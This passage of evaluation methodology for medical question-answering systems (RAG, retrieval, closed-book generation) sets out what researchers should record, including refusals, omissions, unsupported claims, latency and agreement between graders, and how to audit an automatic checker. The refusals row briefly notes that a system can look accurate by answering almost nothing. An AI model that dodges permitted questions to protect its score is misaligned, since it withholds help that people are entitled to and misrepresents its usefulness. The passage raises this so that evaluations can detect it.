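To compare answer retrieval, extraction, RAG and closed-book generation, researchers should give every system the same questions. All but closed-book generation should use the same source texts, and all but answer retrieval should use the same language model. Otherwise a better model or corpus could account for the result. The table lists what researchers should then record.

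| Record | How to measure it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Use real messages, and report each person's country, language and role | A system that handles doctors' tidy questions may fail on patients' own words |
| Unanswered questions | Count refusals separately, and note whether the source texts held an answer | A system can avoid false answers by answering almost nothing |
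| Omissions | Have clinicians list the necessary points, and the harm of missing each, before they see any answer | A bare "yes" can get full marks |
| Unsupported claims | Check each claim against the source and, separately, against current medical advice | True additions count as errors, and faithful copies of old advice count as correct |
| Time | Measure from sending the question to receiving the full answer, and report the slowest 5 per cent as well as the median | A second check or a repeated search looks free |
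| Agreement between graders | Have at least two clinicians and any automatic grader score some of the same answers, and report each one's average | A strict or generous grader can change the result |

An audit of an automatic checker needs to cover the claims it accepts as well as those it flags. If Masimov and colleagues had reviewed only flagged claims, they would have learned only about false alarms. One doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims and found what was probably the larger problem, errors the checker had missed. For a rate as low as 3 per cent, a sample of several hundred would give a much more precise estimate.

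Researchers should also test what people would do without the system, as NOHARM does with its "do nothing" option. For MomConnect, that means testing the helpdesk's answers and how long people wait for them. For a patient in Mumbai, the alternative may be a search engine or a relative. A chatbot that leaves out a warning in one answer in ten could be worse than phoning a nurse but better than getting no advice at all.
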